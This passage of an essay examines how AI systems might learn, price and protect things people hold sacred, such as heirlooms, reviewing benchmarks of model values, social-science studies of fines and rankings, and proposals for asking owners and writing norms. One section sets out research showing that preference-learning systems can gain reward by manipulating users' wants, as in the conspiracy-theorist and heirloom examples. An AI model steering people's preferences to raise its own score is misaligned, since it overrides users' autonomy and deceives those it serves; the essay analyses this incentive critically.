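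Relational values can break these chains. A family may compare breakfasts with one another and with money, and also choose which of the grandmother's things to keep when they move to a smaller flat. If they never weigh an heirloom against money, the data contain two separate rankings. Adding 100 to every heirloom's score, or subtracting 100, would fit their choices equally well. A model with shared features, such as weight or material, would still produce an exchange rate between heirlooms and breakfasts, but that rate would come from the features rather than the family's choices.

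Researchers can use surveys to ask people for a price directly, but respondents may leave it blank or give a protest answer such as zero, as in the Perth watch study.

When an experiment forces a choice, researchers get no blank answers, but they cannot see who would have refused. The Dutch commuters had to vote for or against each plan. In Smeele and colleagues' insurance experiment, 3,521 people opened the survey and 774 finished it. Most of the others dropped out, did not qualify or arrived after the quota for their age group or sex was full. We cannot tell from the published totals how many left because they disliked the question, though several people in the trial runs had been uncomfortable weighing patients' lives against costs.

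One remedy is to include refusals in the data. Chorus and colleagues suggest letting people opt out of a choice and estimating how much more often they do so when it involves a taboo trade-off. A modeller can also treat an owner's refusal to sell the ring for 5,000 euros as a lower limit on its value to them, without guessing how much more it is worth. Both methods still require assumptions, because the modeller has to decide whether a person who gave no answer was offended or bored.

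Most heirlooms never reach even this stage, because nobody makes an offer. Any gold dealer would give the granddaughter about 150 euros for the ring, so an economist could say that she turns down an offer every day. Her refusal shows only that the ring is worth more to her than its gold. Until somebody offers 200 euros, a woman who would sell at that price behaves the same way as one who would never sell.

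Choices that don't involve selling the ring can reveal more. The granddaughter might pay 80 euros to have it resized when she could buy another that fits, or drive two hours back to a hotel where she left it. But each choice shows only that the ring was worth at least that much money or time to her. It doesn't show why, since people also drive back for their phones.

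## How do current AI systems treat things people are attached to?

Suppose the granddaughter asks a household robot to clear out a drawer that contains her grandmother's ring. The robot might throw the ring away because it hasn't learned that people treasure heirlooms. It might have learned this but mistake the ring for a cheap one. Or it might identify the ring as her grandmother's and still throw it away, because it gives more weight to finishing the job.

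A robot controlled by a language model probably has information about heirlooms, since people have written so much about them. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how models act when values conflict, though most involve hotel rooms, coffee mugs or personal dilemmas. None of them tests whether a model can identify which of a person's rings belonged to their grandmother.

The experiments also didn't include the best models available in December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The strongest models tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are weaker and from earlier generations.

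### A robot and a box of mementos

*ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents a benchmark of 8,707 household scenes, one of which resembles the granddaughter's drawer. In that scene, a robot is clearing a storage area to make room for a shelving unit, sorting things into bins for donation or disposal. It returns with an empty bin and finds the owner absorbed in an open box of mementos.

Language models wrote the scenes, starting each one from the details of a real World Values Survey respondent, such as their age, country and household size, along with a room and a time of day. A model described a situation in which a robot faces a difficult choice, then proposed actions that each put a different value first. It also wrote how the people affected might react to each action, and used these reactions to label the action with the value it serves. An image generator then drew what the robot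 would see. Han and colleagues started with 16,000 scenes and used another model to remove flawed ones, and one of the researchers spent about 30 hours checking the remaining pictures.

The researchers tested ten models that roboticists use to interpret images and plan actions. In the first test, each model picked the action it considered most appropriate, and no answer counted as wrong. The researchers sorted the actions into ten kinds of value and calculated Bradley–Terry scores, counting each choice as a win for the value behind it over the values behind the other options. The models tended to put safety, people's routines and people's feelings ahead of privacy and the protection of sensitive information. This is mildly encouraging for the woman with the mementos, but the scores combine all the scenes, so they do not show what any model did about her box.

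In the second test, the researchers told each model which value to put first. When this value differed from the one behind the model's usual choice, the models picked a suitable action 13% to 25% of the time, close to the rate of about 20% expected from guessing. A model that ignored the instruction and repeated its usual choice would have scored zero, so the models did change their choices.

The models failed partly because they often could not identify which value an action served. Even when they could, they chose a suitable action only 16% to 29% of the time. An owner who told such a robot to put her feelings before speed could not count on it to do so, even if it could identify the considerate action.

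After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on part of the benchmark, its success rate in these conflicts rose from 18% to 78% on scenes not used in training. The models whose sizes are stated have only two to eight billion parameters, and the researchers excluded general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The low scores may therefore reflect small models without the right training, and may be weak evidence of how the strongest models would perform.

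The text accompanying the scene with the mementos tells the model what they are, so the scene does not test whether a robot can recognise them. A language model wrote the scene and made the robot uncertain because the owner was absorbed in the box, which is weak evidence that language models have learned that such things matter. Han and colleagues instructed the models that wrote the scenes not to make private memories or a long backstory the only reason a choice was difficult. This makes sense for a benchmark based on pictures, but it rules out cases like the ring. Pets such as cats could appear in a scene, but under the instructions only humans and the robot can count as having a stake in the decision.

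A better test of recognition might put two similar rings in a drawer and hang a photograph of the grandmother wearing one of them. The robot would have to connect the photograph to the right ring without anyone telling it that either ring was special.

### Advice that favours growth over connection

People can also ask a chatbot what to do about something they are attached to. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied the advice of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship and advice from men or women. In one dilemma, a person was deciding whether to move to a city or stay in a small town.

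The researchers first asked GPT-4o to name the main value behind each option in up to four words. For the small-town dilemma, it gave "fulfillment" for moving and "stability" for staying. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels and agreed that 92% were appropriate. The full set contained 2,288 different values, which the researchers grouped by similarity until four broad ones remained: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection.

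Each of the three models then read every dilemma and picked one of the two options without giving a reason. To measure a model's priorities, Chen and colleagues calculated how often each value won when it competed with another. For example, if growth and connection competed in 200 dilemmas and a model picked the growth option in 130, growth would have a winning rate of 65% against connection. A value's overall score is the average of its winning rates against the other three. All three models consistently put exploration and growth above benevolence and connection, overall and within the different forums. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of choices unchanged, so the result does not come from a bias toward the first option.

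It is less clear that the models chose these options because they favour growth. Each label reduces an option to one value, and a model may have picked the option for another reason. People are also more likely to ask strangers about a friendship when it is going badly. If many of the friends in these posts were unkind or unreliable, someone who cares a lot about friendship could rightly advise moving on.

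The dilemmas also mostly concern relationships and careers rather than possessions. A model that often recommends a new job over staying near friends might still recommend that the granddaughter keep her ring, since keeping it would rarely mean giving up an opportunity. The tendency seems more relevant to choices such as whether to sell a family home and move abroad, where growth and attachment conflict.

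### Selling for less than the buying price

The endowment effect is easy to test in language models because each question needs only a line or two of text. In Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues' *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), GPT-4o hardly showed the effect in management scenarios, scoring 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Later models asked less to sell a thing than they would pay to buy it, the opposite of what people do. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) asked models to price ordinary new goods such as a plain white mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella. In one version, models stated the lowest price they would accept for an item they had "just been given", and in the other, the most they would pay for an item they did not own. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reasons before it answers, would sell for $5.17 on average but pay $7.89.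 Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B also set lower prices for selling than for buying.

Qwen3-4B also showed little sign of loss aversion when Tak and colleagues offered it coin-flip gambles. This could explain why it did not price things it owned higher, but not why it priced them lower.

The model may have taken an offer to sell as a sign that the owner wanted to get rid of the item. The researchers tested this with two new descriptions. Qwen3-4B asked for $3.84 when the owner had bought the item but now wanted to get rid of it, and $4.13 when the item was an unexpected gift that somebody else wanted to buy. The owner's eagerness to sell seemed to lower the price a little, but even for the gift, the model asked for far less than the $7.89 it would pay.

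Tak and colleagues suggest that developers train models to be so helpful that the models quote a fair price instead of one that favors themselves. Another explanation is that the models were estimating market prices, not the value of owning something. Someone who guesses that mugs sell for between $5 and $8 might answer $5 when asked for a minimum and $8 when asked for a maximum, whoever owns the mug.

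Whatever the cause, a person would lose money by letting an assistant trade at these prices. The result does not show how the models would price an heirloom, because every item was new and had no history, and even the gift came from no particular person. A more informative experiment would ask a model the Perth survey's question about a watch and see whether the model's price depended on who the watch came from, or whether it refused to name a price.

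### Prices that change with the wording

An assistant that makes decisions for someone has to estimate what things are worth to that person. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to accept or refuse money in return for a user's discomfort, such as a long walk, a delayed meal or an electric shock. It varied the payment to find the amount at which each model was equally likely to accept or refuse.

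The table shows this amount for making a user wait an hour for an appointment. In one version the prompt describes "the user", and in the other the user asks for help in the first person.

| Model | About "the user" | In the first person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 |
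| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 |

The change of wording more than halved GPT-4o's price and more than doubled DeepSeek-V3's, though the wait was still an hour. All these models are now old. Mixtral's refusals do not seem to follow a sensible principle. It turned down €1,000 for a shock at only 10% of the user's pain tolerance, which resembles a person's refusal to sell something at any price, but it also turned down €1,000 for a ten-kilometre walk and accepted less than 10 cents to leave the user hungry for an hour.

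*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model chose between pairs of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel on behalf of a user. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and extras such as access to the hotel club. The researchers fitted a random utility model to 240 choices to estimate what each language model would pay for each feature.

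By this measure, GPT-4o's estimated willingness to pay for a harbour view was 116 Hong Kong dollars, but 365 when the researchers swapped the order of the rooms. Part of this difference may be noise, since the smaller figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Not all language models give such unstable prices. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three, was the steadiest, with estimates of 264 and 241 dollars that also changed little when the researchers paraphrased the questions. Paraphrasing changed Llama's estimates so much that some fell below zero, which would mean paying to avoid a benefit.

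When Reusens and colleagues made the description more flattering by adding a few lines about sunsets and famous people's boats, the value of the view almost doubled even for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. The new text gave reasons to like the view, so a person might have paid more too. But this sensitivity could be a problem for an assistant comparing a jeweller's enthusiastic description of a new ring with an owner's inventory that says "ring, gold, old".

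The models also overreacted to information about the user. When given three earlier choices in which the user had taken the more expensive room, they assigned six to ten times as much value to hotel club access. A machine that learns from a few of the granddaughter's purchases might make a similar mistake, such as taking three expensive presents as evidence that she cares little about money.

### Do a model's choices reveal settled values?

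These experiments infer what a model values from its choices, which assumes that the choices follow from reasonably stable values. Earlier research found that larger language models are more consistent when choosing between pairs of outcomes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, applied a stricter test: if a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

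Researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model passed for a pair of topics if improving the statement never made the model less likely to choose it. On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1% with reasoning switched on.

One small reversal among the seven versions was enough to fail, although models generally chose better versions more often. They also ranked the versions correctly about 97% of the time when comparing them directly. They failed mainly when they had to weigh an improvement against something of a different kind, as a choice between an heirloom and money requires.

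Larger models were not always more consistent. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini passed 74.3%, so it is hard to predict how today's strongest models would do. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but much less on some subjects than on others. It raised GPT-5.4's score from 56% to 90% on questions about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion. If results on sacred land are similar to those on religion, a model's answer to one offer for a burial ground would be a poor predictor of its answer to a better offer.

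## Can measuring and optimising preferences wear these values away?

An assistant that runs a household for years could make thousands of decisions about things the family cares about. It might lose a ring by mistake, but its decisions might also gradually change how much the family cares about such things. This could happen in four ways. The assistant might ignore an object's history and keep replacing old things with better ones. It might put prices on favours and gifts, so that the family comes to think of them as purchases. The family might adopt the assistant's scores as their own standard. Or the assistant might influence them to want things that are easier to provide.

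The evidence that people respond like this comes from day-care centres, university rankings, government agencies and other human institutions. Applying it to AI is mostly extrapolation, although researchers have shown mathematically that some training methods reward an AI system for changing what people want.

### A dam on Yavapai land

For more than 40 years, the US Bureau of Reclamation promoted the Orme Dam in central Arizona, which would have forced the Yavapai people off their land at Fort McDowell. In *Legally Mediated Identity*, the sociologist Wendy Espeland found that the bureau's reports did not mention the Yavapai for the first 30 of those years. The bureau began to consider them only because the National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to study the effects of their projects. In 1976 the bureau's consultants reasoned that the Yavapai had survived earlier forced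 relocations and would probably survive this one.

From 1978, a new group of planners tried to make the decision more rational through commensuration, which means expressing different things on a common scale. They scored each plan's effect on social well-being by rating and weighting the relocation of the Yavapai, the relocation of some other residents, and the reduction in flooding.

The Yavapai's ancestors had died on this land, and President Theodore Roosevelt had promised that nobody would force the tribe off it again. But the planners compared plans by their future consequences, and the past is the same whichever plan goes ahead. Espeland concludes that such a method cannot take meaningful account of history. That seems too strong, because building the dam would have broken Roosevelt's promise, and the planners could have counted this against the dam, just as a utility function can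 count whether someone took money for a ring. Even so, many Yavapai objected to any number that made their land comparable with flood control. When they refused to discuss a price, some officials and politicians took this for bargaining.

A household assistant could make a similar mistake if its preference model didn't account for an object's history. It might replace a chipped teapot with an undamaged one, then an old desk with an adjustable one, and each swap would raise its score. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o had a similar effect on users who were attached to it, although people, not a machine, made that decision.

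Leaving the Yavapai's values out of the calculation did not wear those values away. In 1981 the Secretary of the Interior, James Watt, decided against the dam, and the Yavapai still celebrate the victory every year. Espeland found that years of explaining what the land meant to them had deepened their attachment to it. The formal process also helped them, because the law made the bureau prepare alternatives. Espeland writes that without an acceptable one, the bureau would surely have built the dam. For the Yavapai, a poor measurement was better than the 30 years in which nobody had counted them. But they knew about the plan in time to protest, whereas a family might learn of an assistant's decision only after the teapot was gone.

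### Fines at Israeli day-care centres

When parents collect a child late, a teacher has to stay behind. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a 1998 experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where the parents' contract did not specify what would happen if they were late. Six of the centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. For comparison, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The other four had no fine. After 12 weeks, the six centres dropped the fine without explaining why.

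| Average late pickups per centre each week | Six centres with a fine | Four centres without |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| First month of the fine (weeks 5–8) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Rest of the fine period (weeks 9–16) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| After the fine ended (weeks 17–20) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled at the centres with a fine, and it stayed high after the fine ended. One explanation is crowding out, in which a payment or penalty displaces a social or moral motive. Parents may at first have seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they should not abuse, and later as a service they could buy. That alone doesn't explain why they kept coming late once the service was free again, so Gneezy and Rustichini have to add that people who start treating something as a commodity go on doing so.

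But purely selfish parents might have behaved the same way. Before the fine, they did not know whether the centre would expel a child whose parents were often late. A small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and removing it did not make the manager seem any stricter. If so, the fine did not destroy goodwill, because the parents had never been punctual out of goodwill. Gneezy and Rustichini could not rule out either explanation.

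Another of their experiments is harder to explain by fear of punishment. They paid people 60 shekels to take part and gave them 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised a further tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. The tiny sum may have made them think of the test as a badly paid job, or just annoyed them.

### Do fines always backfire?

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) turned the Haifa study into an online survey about an imaginary day-care centre. People expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and the researchers did not find the change in moral attitudes that Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. This is some evidence against crowding out, but people may predict their own behaviour badly when no real teacher is waiting for them.

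A real fine also reduced late pickups in the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, which began charging late parents at its 32 after-school centres in 2013. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents and explained the trouble lateness caused the staff. The fine increased with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and as a last resort the town could exclude a child.

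Deschamps and Pénin think that this approach preserved parents' moral motives. But the threat of exclusion would also deter a selfish parent, so the result does not establish what happened in Haifa. The figures also compare one year with the next, and other things may have changed between the two.

Deschamps and Pénin describe other cases in which offering money backfired. Swiss citizens were less willing to accept a nuclear waste site near their homes when offered compensation. Moderate payments reduced the amount of blood students offered to give, but larger payments increased it again. The effect of money therefore seems to depend on how much people are offered and what they think the offer means.

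A price can change a relationship in this way only if people know about it. Suppose a family's assistant privately estimates that a neighbour's help in the garden is worth 40 euros. Someone who thinks refusing to price a friendship is part of being a friend may object, but the neighbour will probably go on helping. If the assistant sends him 40 euros, he may feel insulted or start to wonder whether it is enough. None of these studies involved an AI system, so it is unclear whether he would blame the software or the family.

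### When a score becomes the goal

People can also adopt a measure as their goal when nobody pays or fines them. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes two friends, John and Shelley, on a long holiday in Europe. They skipped the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when their Fitbits showed they had not walked enough that day.

What Nguyen calls value capture happens when someone whose values are subtle or still developing meets a simplified version of them, often a number, and that version comes to dominate their decisions. A person who uses a step count as a rough guide to health has not been captured, as long as they sometimes check whether using it is making them healthier. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says the simplified version can come from technologies as well as institutions.

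Nguyen's main evidence comes from research on American law schools by Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. The schools once had different missions, such as academic research or serving the local community, so applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. After *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, most applicants seemed to care mainly about getting into the "best" one. Employers also care about the rankings, so some applicants may just have wanted a good job. That incentive does not explain why governments became so eager to rise in the United Nations' Human Development Index, since a higher position brought no concrete reward.

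People can also start basing their decisions on a measure while they still describe their values as before. Suppose an app scored the granddaughter's possessions by how often she handled them. She might still say that family history mattered most to her, but throw out everything with a low score, including her grandfather's letters, which she had not opened for years. This is an extrapolation from step counts and rankings, and people may resist a score for keepsakes more than one for exercise.

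The Yavapai resisted planners' numbers that they had never asked for, whereas people buy Fitbits because they want the motivation. Nguyen accepts that this motivation can be worth losing some subtlety. But a standard measure may suit a particular person badly. Nguyen was miserable trying to climb harder and harder rock faces, and much happier trying to climb gracefully. What a keepsake means varies even more from person to person, so a standard score would probably fit it worse.

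### Making people easier to satisfy

Systems that learn what people want usually treat those wants as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when wants change and the system can influence them. In its model, a person's state of mind, *θ*, includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function, *R*, which scores what the system does. The system's actions can change the person's state of mind, and therefore how they score later actions.

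Many recommender systems learn from clicks, which reflect what a user wants at that moment. If *a*₀ is the system's first action, *θ*₀ is the user's state of mind at the time, and so on, such a system roughly maximises this total:

*R*(*a*₀, *θ*₀) + *R*(*a*₁, *θ*₁) + *R*(*a*₂, *θ*₂) + …

In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores 100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore score highest by converting him, although he would have objected beforehand.

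The same reasoning could apply to heirlooms. Suppose the granddaughter rates her assistant every week. The assistant can get at most 6 while it has to work around her grandmother's things, but it would get 8 if she stopped caring about them. Persuading her takes four weeks and annoys her so much that she rates it 2 each week. The assistant loses 16 points over those weeks and then gains 2 a week, so persuading her gives it a higher total if it plans more than 12 weeks ahead.

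Carroll and colleagues proved a result for simple cases in which a person can change only once and cannot change back. If the system can get a higher average score after the change than it ever could without it, then over a long enough period its best policy is to change the person. This incentive can also strengthen attachment. If devoted users gave a chatbot higher ratings, for example, training would reward it for encouraging devotion.

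The obvious remedy, judging everything by the person's original preferences, may preserve preferences that are bad for them. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would try to keep him believing in them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Another remedy, making the system plan only one step ahead, prevents slow persuasion but not quick tricks such as clickbait.

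Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found problems with all of them. One of their own proposals allows a system to influence someone only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the system doing nothing. This rule would protect Bob, but in many cases the only policy it allows is to do nothing.

The paper contains proofs and invented examples, with no data on people. It shows that some objectives reward a system for influencing its users. It doesn't show how often real systems would learn to do this, or how easily people would give up an attachment they had held for years. Pressure might strengthen such an attachment, as it did for the Yavapai.

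### Side effects inside a model

When developers adjust how a model treats one value, they may also change how it treats another. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) measured this in four language models. The study did not examine people, so it provides no evidence that anyone's attachments grow weaker.

Chen and Shen built a dataset of 29,568 items, each pairing a social situation with an action that supported or violated a value. Four models rated such actions on a five-point scale before and after the researchers steered them towards security or away from power, pleasure or excitement. In most tests, they steered a model by adding two, four or eight examples to its instructions. They trained only one model, the small Qwen3-4B. Their "tax" measures how closely the changes in different values went together across items, and it would be close to zero if the values changed independently.

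A bigger change in the intended value did not necessarily come with a higher tax. With eight examples, steering Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite away from pleasure produced a large change of 0.83 and a tax of 0.13. The same method moved GPT-4o mini's attitude to excitement by 0.14 in the wrong direction, with a similar tax of 0.12.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to give less weight to power, using two methods. Training on pairs of better and worse answers changed this value by up to 0.125, with a tax between 0.12 and 0.16. Training on examples of good answers moved it at most 0.03 in the intended direction and, early in training, 0.08 in the wrong direction, with a tax between 0.10 and 0.13. In their discussion, the researchers nevertheless report higher gains for the second method, so the comparison needs checking.

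Tradition, conformity and security were often among the values most closely tied to the others. Respect for tradition is one reason communities preserve holy sites, so a developer who made a model more cautious might unintentionally change its advice about a burial ground. But Chen and Shen count both helpful and harmful changes as part of the tax, so a high tax on tradition does not mean that the model respects tradition less.

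### Keeping money and love together

Money does not always push relationships aside. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer found that people earmark it, treating sums differently depending on who earned them, how, and whom they are for. *Relational accounting* (Wherry, 2016) explains that economists usually treat the dollars in a household budget as interchangeable, and that Zelizer's research shows why they often aren't. Suppose the granddaughter inherits 1,000 euros along with the ring. She might spend the money on a family reunion but feel uneasy about using it to pay the electricity bill, because it has acquired some relational value of its own.

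Psychologists have found that people treat equal sums differently even when no relationship is involved. In a study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that Wherry describes, 68% of people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% would do so to save $5 on a $125 one. This supports Zelizer's claim that people do not treat money as fully fungible, but not her claim that relationships are the reason. The Kula fits her explanation better, because its participants keep barter separate from gifts.

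If Zelizer is right, an assistant could handle a family's money without damaging their relationships, as long as it respected the distinctions they make. But it could do harm even if it never put a price on anything sacred, for example by moving the grandmother's 1,000 euros into a general account that paid more interest.

Some taboos may also be better lost. According to Wherry, Zelizer's historical research found people asking whether it was godly to bet on death, as buyers of life insurance in effect do. Many people now buy it to look after their families, who don't seem to have lost anything by it. Hanson argues similarly that reluctance to calculate leads people to pay for medical care that does them no good.

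A system that protected every existing value would therefore protect harmful taboos along with valuable ones. Someone would have to decide which taboos were harmful before a system could wear away only those. The cautious test that Carroll and colleagues propose avoids this decision, but it could stop an assistant from recommending life insurance to a man who thinks it wicked. He might be grateful after changing his mind, but the test also counts his current opinion.

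## What could be used besides choices?

Taboo penalties and an "incomparable" button help a machine learn more from people's choices, but neither helps when there are no choices to learn from, as with a ring that nobody has ever tried to buy. The simplest alternative is to ask the ring's owner about it.

### Asking the owner

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo et al., 2026) describes a system that lets a household robot ask people about their belongings while they use them. The user wears smart glasses that share their view with the robot. Software picks out an object, such as a cup, and looks up household tasks in which the robot might handle it. A language model then lists personal facts that could change how the robot should do those tasks. For each fact, the model must give two possible answers and explain how the robot would act differently depending on the answer.

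After removing facts the robot already knows, the model scores each remaining fact for relevance to what the user is doing and for usefulness, each from 0 to 2. The system multiplies the two scores and asks about the fact with the highest result. If every result is zero, it asks nothing. If someone is drinking from a cup, the robot might ask what they usually drink from it.

Hu and colleagues tested the system with 18 people, who tidied three boxes of five objects in a laboratory arranged like a home. With one box, the participants decided what to tell the robot. With another, the robot asked questions while they tidied, and with the third, it asked them afterwards. The robot could ask at most three questions about each object.

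| Average rating from 1 to 7 (higher is worse) | Person decides what to say | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of judging what the robot still needed to know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Need to recall how they had handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

The differences in interruption and workload could be due to chance. Eleven of the 18 participants liked questions during the task best. One said that without questions they would have left out things that seemed self-evident. The granddaughter might likewise leave out whose ring it was, since everyone in her family knows.

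Hu and colleagues did not test questions about sentimental value. They supplied the objects, including a watch, and asked participants to treat them as household belongings. They suggest that a robot could learn who owns the watch, when the owner wears it, whether others may borrow it and where it belongs, but they do not suggest asking who it came from. They also did not measure how accurate the robot's knowledge was.

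The system's rule for choosing questions could also fail to select one about the ring. The glasses cannot detect a ring in a closed drawer. Even if the granddaughter takes it out, "Who gave you this?" would score zero for usefulness unless the model included the possibility that the answer affects whether the robot may throw the ring away.

Questions also take time. At three per object, a home with 1,000 possessions could need 3,000 questions. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by having a robot ask who owns an object only when it is unsure. A language model scores each member of the household as a possible owner, based on their role in the family and a log of who has handled the object. A statistical method turns the scores into a set of plausible owners, and the robot asks only if the set is large. In a simulated home, it identified exactly the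 right owner or owners 98.8% of the time. But the method measures only uncertainty about who owns an object, so a robot that was sure the ring belonged to the granddaughter would not ask what it means to her.

Designers can also tell a robot how bad each mistake would be. A prompt from *CATWAY* (2026) sets a penalty of 20 for doing something forbidden. The penalty for asking a question is 1 if the instruction was clear and permitted, and 2 if it was forbidden. Suppose the owner has told the robot to empty the drawer, and *p* is the probability that throwing out the ring is forbidden. The expected penalty is 20*p* for throwing it out and 1 + *p* for asking, so the robot should ask if *p* is above 1/19, or about 5%. This would protect the ring if the robot knew that old rings are often heirlooms, but if it put *p* at 1%, it would throw the ring away without asking.

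A robot that remembers what people tell it or what it sees them do holds a record of their private lives. *COOL* (2026), which describes a robot that learns who owns what by watching people, recommends clear consent procedures and limits on what the robot stores and for how long. One of Hu and colleagues' participants wanted the system to process everything locally and send nothing to the company. A record of what each possession means would be more sensitive than a record of who uses which cup, because a blackmailer could use it to choose what to steal.

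The owner can also be wrong. If the aunt has secretly replaced the ring, the granddaughter will sincerely tell the robot that it was her grandmother's.

### Norms for a good assistant

A new housekeeper can know not to throw away a family's rings without knowing what the rings mean to them. Similarly, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of trying to satisfy its user's preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on those standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would keep reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against one another, which rules out using it for anyone who thinks it wrong to put a price on a friendship.

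This works well for the cat. A reasonable standard for household assistants would forbid cooking pets no matter how hungry the children were, and the robot would not have to estimate what this cat meant to this family. Russell objects to hand-written rules because programmers will overlook cases. His objection applies here too, but a broad standard, such as not destroying an employer's possessions without permission, covers many cases nobody thought to list.

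Standards help less with things that look worthless, since a conscientious housekeeper might well throw out Cohen's eraser. Standards also depend on agreement. At Oak Flat, the mining company and the Apache would both expect a say in the standard, but they disagree about the question it would have to settle.

Researchers have since worked on how machines could learn and reason about norms. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that looks for shared behaviour that people's individual desires do not explain. If Moose villagers could each profit from selling land and none of them did, a machine could infer a norm against selling it. The method would not work for the ring, because one woman's refusal to sell is not a shared practice. Another method simulates a bargain among the people affected to find a rule they would all accept. A machine that knew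 what each member of a family cared about could use this second method to work out when they would let it discard old things.

Following a norm is easier when somebody states it. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for a simulated household robot, set during a family's celebration of Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. One of its six parts checks whether the robot follows norms that the researchers give it, though they did not set out to test Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal. The models tested include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. All the leading models did worst on a different part, in which requests affect several people, and they had particular trouble when those requests competed. Heirlooms often cause such conflicts. If one sister asks the robot to clear their grandmother's flat and the other wants to keep everything, a norm of obeying the user does not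 settle which sister to obey.

### Writing down why something matters

Edelman and colleagues doubt that a machine can ask good questions without some idea of what a value is. For example, to find out whether someone values integrity, you might ask what they would do when the truth is unkind, but you need to understand integrity to think of that question. The suggested questions about the watch have the same weakness, because they come from a list of household tasks rather than an account of why people treasure things.

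Edelman and colleagues therefore call for "thick models of value", structured descriptions of what people value, why, and how their values fit together. A list of preferences may show that a woman puts her career before her relationships, but not whether she is ambitious or under pressure from others. Plain text, such as the principles AI companies write for their chatbots, can state reasons, but Edelman and colleagues argue that it leaves the machine to reinterpret words like "helpful" in each new situation.

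A thick description of the ring might record that the granddaughter keeps it because her grandmother wore it, that she may give it to a relative but not sell it, and that a jeweller may resize it but not melt it. A robot with this description could turn down a perfect copy even if nobody had offered her one before, which a robot that had only a record of her refusals to sell could not do.

The paper's main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues' method for deciding how a chatbot should handle difficult requests. A language model interviews people about a case, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when responding. Some people who first wanted to quote the Bible later mentioned whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judge whether someone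 would become wiser by following one value instead of another in that situation. An algorithm combines these judgements to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

This is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but they could find it fair even if it described their values badly. It also seems better suited to public questions than to keepsakes, because the granddaughter's love of the ring does not have to be wiser than her cousin's indifference to it.

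A more basic difficulty is that the method records general criteria. If the granddaughter's criterion is "keeps me close to my grandmother", the brooch may meet it as well as the ring does, so a machine could treat them as interchangeable. The family loves this cat, not whichever animal best meets their criteria for a cat, so a description of what they value would have to refer to that particular cat. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical.

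### Leaving things as they are

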